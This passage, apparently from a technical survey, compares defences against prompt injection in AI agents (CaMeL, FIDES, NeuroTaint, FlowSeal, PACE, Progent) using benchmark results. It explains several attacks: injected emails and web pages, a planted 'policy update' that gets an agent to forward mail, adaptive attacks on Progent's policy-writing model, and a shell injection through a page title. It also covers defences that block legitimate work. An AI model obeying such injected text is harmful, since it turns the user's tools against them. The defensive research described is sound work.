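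CaMeLoT, their extension of CaMeL, checks the plan before any tool runs. It converts the program into a finite-state machine, a map of every point the program can reach and every move between those points. A model checker, which is ordinary software for testing rules against such maps, then looks for a path that breaks a rule. One rule about payments is

AG(send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted)).

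AG means "at every point on every path", so the rule forbids the plan from ever sending money with a tainted recipient or amount. If the checker finds a violation, it returns the path that caused it, which the planning model can use to repair the plan. For the disconnected computer, the repair would be to add the approval step.

The checker rejects some safe plans because it treats loops as if they could repeat any number of times. It also can't test a rule that depends on an actual value, such as whether an address is on the user's list, so CaMeL still has to check those rules while the program runs.

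### FIDES

A planning model that writes its whole program in advance has difficulty with tasks where the next step depends on what it finds. FIDES, developed by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, keeps the usual agent loop, in which the model chooses one action at a time. It hides data from the model only when showing it would make the context's label more restrictive.

1. Each tool returns its results with labels on the individual fields. A bank transaction, for example, might have a trusted date and an untrusted description.
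2. FIDES shows the planning model the fields that don't raise the context's label and replaces the others with the names of variables.
3. The planning model can pass a variable to another tool without reading it.
4. It can also ask a quarantined model a question about a variable. The answer goes into a new variable.
5. If the planning model opens a variable, the context takes on that variable's label.
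6. Before each tool call, a policy engine checks the labels on the call and its arguments, and refuses the call if they don't meet the policy.

Suppose a user asks the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The planning model's next step depends on whether there is a request. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, then let the planning model read it. The answer is still untrusted, but it contains only one bit. Someone who controls an email could cause an unwanted event but couldn't use that bit to give the planning model a new instruction.

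Costa and colleagues add each value's type to its label and order the types by how much information they can hold, from yes-or-no answers to choices from a list to free text. A policy can then accept an untrusted yes-or-no answer but refuse untrusted free text. The version they tested did not use this feature because they found it unnecessary for most AgentDojo tasks.

The table compares FIDES with a basic agent that has one label for its whole context, and with a variable-passing agent that hides every tool result in a variable it can't open. All three used GPT-4o. The last column shows the average result across the four AgentDojo environments, without attacks.

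| Agent | Policy checks | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | No | 152 | 84% |
| Basic | Yes | 0 | 42% |
| Variable-passing | Yes | 0 | 46% |
| FIDES | No | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES | Yes | 0 | 50% |

The policy checks stopped the attacks even on the basic agent, but they also reduced the number of tasks it completed. FIDES recovered some of that loss, raising the completion rate from 42% to 50%. With o1, a stronger reasoning model from OpenAI, its lead over the basic agent grew to 16 percentage points. FIDES with GPT-4o still completed far fewer tasks than an agent without any protection. Some of this gap was intentional, because many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids.

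The zeros in the table depend on two choices by Costa and colleagues. AgentDojo has no labels of its own, so they labelled a field untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company deploying FIDES won't know in advance where attacks will appear. Costa and colleagues also reviewed AgentDojo's verdicts by hand and removed cases they considered misjudged, including actions that the policy had permitted. Before this review, AgentDojo's results included three successful attacks against FIDES with policy checks.

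### Influence that leaves no mark

Labels on values can miss information that an agent reveals through its choice of actions. For example, a user might ask an assistant to cancel a gym membership if a medical report mentions a heart condition. The cancellation contains no text from the report, but the gym could guess what the report said. Costa and colleagues prove only that FIDES can prevent undesired direct flows. They consider a stronger guarantee too restrictive because it would forbid almost every publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret. CaMeL has a similar gap. Its developers demonstrated two leaks, one of which used an error that an attacker could trigger.

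*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes part of this difficulty to Python. Errors can change the order in which a Python program runs, and a program can inspect itself while running, so it is hard to prove where information goes. The paper recommends a purpose-built language with simple conditions and bounded loops.

An attacker can also control an agent indirectly. For example, a planted "policy update" might persuade an agent to forward all future emails to an outsider, but the forwarded emails would contain none of the planted text. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which was built to detect this kind of influence. It was also built to detect planted text that the model has reworded, or that the agent stored in one session and used in another.

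NeuroTaint examines an agent's log after the run and doesn't block anything. It builds a graph of where data came from, including data that passed through long-term memory. For each sensitive action, it compares the action's arguments with the earlier untrusted text. It looks for a unique marker that it had added to the text, then for shared wording, then for similar meaning, both in the whole document and in short passages. If it finds no match, it asks a language model whether the agent would still have taken the action if the untrusted text had been replaced with something neutral.

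Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, their own set of 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. Untrusted data influenced a sensitive action in half of the scenarios.

| | Influences found (of 200) | False alarms (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 187 | 16 |
| FIDES | 108 | 106 |

FIDES performed about as well as chance on TaintBench, but this comparison probably makes it look worse than it is. FIDES is designed to refuse unsafe calls, so it can reasonably treat any path from untrusted data to a sensitive tool as dangerous. TaintBench counts this as a false alarm if the data didn't affect the action. FIDES also reported nothing on four of the 20 frameworks, which looks more like an integration problem than a failure of its labels.

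NeuroTaint found 37 of the 40 cases in which untrusted text had changed the agent's decision without appearing in the arguments. Most of its 13 misses overall involved text that had been reworded several times or passed through memory. The audit added only a quarter of a second per run on average, but it can't take back an email that the agent has already sent. The model that makes the final judgement also reads the agent's original history, so an attacker might be able to influence it.

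Rewording is also a problem for confidentiality. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowSeal, which labels private records by owner, based on where they came from, and intercepts every call that writes or shares data. A separate model, which never sees the conversation, then compares the proposed output with the protected records. In one test, where an outsider invited the agent to contribute to a shared document without injecting any instructions, FlowSeal reduced leaks from 52.2% to 0.5%. Across all the tests, it leaked at most 3.3% of the private items and completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative. Its rules determine when to check an output, but the check itself depends on a model's judgement.

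### PACE and the value of knowing what the user authorised

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines tracking with permissions. Like Progent, it intercepts each tool call just before it runs, and then makes two checks.

The path check uses a graph of the data the agent has read, the calls it has made and the effects of those calls. The check looks for routes from untrusted or protected data to an unsafe effect, then finds the set of links with the lowest total weight that it can cut to leave no route. Past calls can't be changed, so it can only cut links in the proposed call, usually by blocking that call.

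The effect check lists what the call would do, such as which file it would change and how long the change would last. It then compares these effects with permissions derived from the user's request. Text from the model or a tool can't widen those permissions.

Li and colleagues proved their guarantees for a strict version of PACE but tested a more lenient one. In the lenient version, the effect check can restore a call that the path check has blocked, so the guarantee about paths does not cover that call.

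The researchers ran PACE on eight benchmarks with three models, and ran earlier defences for comparison. The AgentDojo results below give the success rate of the most effective group of attacks, then the share of tasks completed.

| Agent's model | No defence | CaMeL | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 48.0% / 62.6% | 0.3% / 35.1% | 0.0% / 59.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99.8% / 75.7% | 28.1% / 60.0% | 5.1% / 75.3% |
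| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100.0% / 73.8% | 36.1% / 57.0% | 8.1% / 72.1% |

CaMeL does much worse here than in its original evaluation. The attacks and models are different, and the policies may be too, which matters because CaMeL can block only what its policies forbid. On WASP, a benchmark of web tasks, attacks succeeded more often with FIDES than with no defence on all three models, and Qwen completed no tasks with FIDES. Labels seem unlikely to help attackers, so FIDES was probably a poor fit for the benchmark. These results show at least that such defences are hard to move from one setting to another.

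Li and colleagues then tested the parts of PACE separately on 1,167 cases with Qwen. On AgentDojo, either check alone reduced successful attacks from 37.4% to zero, but task completion fell from 76.8% to 13.6% with the path check and to 64.6% with the effect check. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, the path check flagged 88% of calls for intervention, and an agent that relied on it alone completed no tasks.

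No alternative was more secure than the full system, but simpler combinations often matched it, and Li and colleagues attribute most of the gain to the effect check. This suggests that whether the user authorised an effect matters more than whether untrusted data could have influenced it. The two partly overlap, because the effect check also uses the origin of a call's arguments. The result fits the test by Aljumaily and colleagues, in which permissions tied to the user's request stopped most of the attacks that argument checks had let through.

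### Attackers who know the defence

Most published results for these systems come from fixed sets of attacks. Narisetty and colleagues warn that the same kind of testing once made filters and specially trained models look strong, until Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each one. A rule in code should be harder to defeat than a filter, since attackers can't get past it by rewording a prompt. They have to mislead whatever writes the rules or find a harmful action that the rules allow.

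Progent's weak point is the language model that writes and updates its policies. Narisetty and colleagues targeted it with an injection that presented the harmful action as a routine part of the task. They tested the attack on part of AgentDojo, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model.

| | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
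| Progent, adapted attack | 2.6% | 25.8% |

The adapted attack did no better than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its gentler wording also made the agent less likely to obey, so the attack's weakness may explain the result as much as the defence does. They work for LaunchSafe, which is building security tools on the same principle, but they describe the test as a single small data point.

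Li and colleagues ran an automated search with up to 50 attempts on each of 30 AgentDojo cases. It succeeded in 21 cases against an undefended agent and in none against PACE. With only 30 cases, the true success rate against PACE could be as high as about 11%.

Neither test was designed to find attacks that stay within the user's permissions, which are the attacks a strict check is least able to stop. Li and colleagues chose only targets outside what the user had authorised, and Narisetty and colleagues leave attacks through permitted tools for their next experiment. Benchmarks don't fill the gap yet either, since none of those catalogued in *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests the whole chain by which data influences an agent's actions.

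### What the restrictions cost

The most serious practical objection to tracking is that it blocks too much legitimate work. In Li and colleagues' tests, CaMeL completed at most 3.75% of AgentDyn tasks. PACE came within three percentage points of the undefended agent on the full benchmarks, but in the smaller study of its components, it halved the number of AgentDyn tasks completed.

Developers can reduce over-restriction with more precise labels. Costa and colleagues cite a method that estimates which messages influenced a model's answer and copies only their labels. This would have let the museum assistant keep a trusted context if the page had no effect on its decision, but a wrong estimate would remove a needed label. They also suggest giving the planning model the labels and policies so that it can look for a permitted route. Better models also help, as o1 did with FIDES, because they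 make fewer mistakes with variables.

Some tasks will remain difficult however precise the labels are. If a user asks an agent to carry out the requests in an email, untrusted text has to determine what the agent does. CaMeL can ask the user to approve such actions, but people who see many approval prompts tend to accept them without much thought. Narisetty and colleagues consider this the deepest open problem in the field.

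Someone also has to write and maintain the policies, which CaMeL's developers acknowledge as a limitation. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, finds such rules hard to think through and is nervous about leaving them to ordinary users. But not every tool needs its own policy. Costa and colleagues covered all of AgentDojo with three general policies, and PACE derives permissions from each request. CaMeLoT can use a language model to turn a request into formal rules, and ordinary code then rejects any that are malformed or refer to tools that don't exist. A rule that passes these checks may still fail to express what the user wanted.

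The extra computation varies widely between systems. In Narisetty and colleagues' test, Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task, far more than one would expect of tracking in general from CaMeL's increase in tokens. Costa and colleagues did not optimise FIDES for speed and expect to save time by combining several questions to the quarantined model into one. Even a large increase might be justified for an agent that makes payments, but it would be harder to justify for one that only looks up opening hours.

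### Wrong labels and unrepaired tools

Tracking guarantees hold only if the initial labels are correct. These systems normally treat the user's own message as trusted, but users often paste in text from other sources. If the museum assistant's user had copied the web page into the request, an injection in it would have had the user's authority. Narisetty and colleagues also report that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. Treating unlabelled data as untrusted would be safer, but the agent would then refuse more legitimate calls.

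Confidentiality labels can be wrong too. Costa and colleagues infer an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients, although people may have shared it more widely. They also mention that an organisation could relabel a document as trusted after a classifier finds no injection in it. Any attack the classifier missed would then pass every later check.

Correct labels don't fix a flawed tool. Suppose the museum assistant can also save a page under its title, using a tool that pastes the title into a shell command. Titles are usually harmless, so the policy might permit untrusted ones. The tracker would then correctly label a malicious title as untrusted, the policy would allow it, and the tool would run the attacker's command. A stricter policy could block untrusted titles, but its author would have to know that passing them to this tool was dangerous. A developer who knew that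 could instead have the tool start the program without a shell and keep the feature.

Trusted data can trigger the same flaws. For example, the apostrophe in the surname O'Brien can break an SQL query when a tool pastes the name into it. If another program can call the tool directly, that program's data bypasses the agent's tracker.
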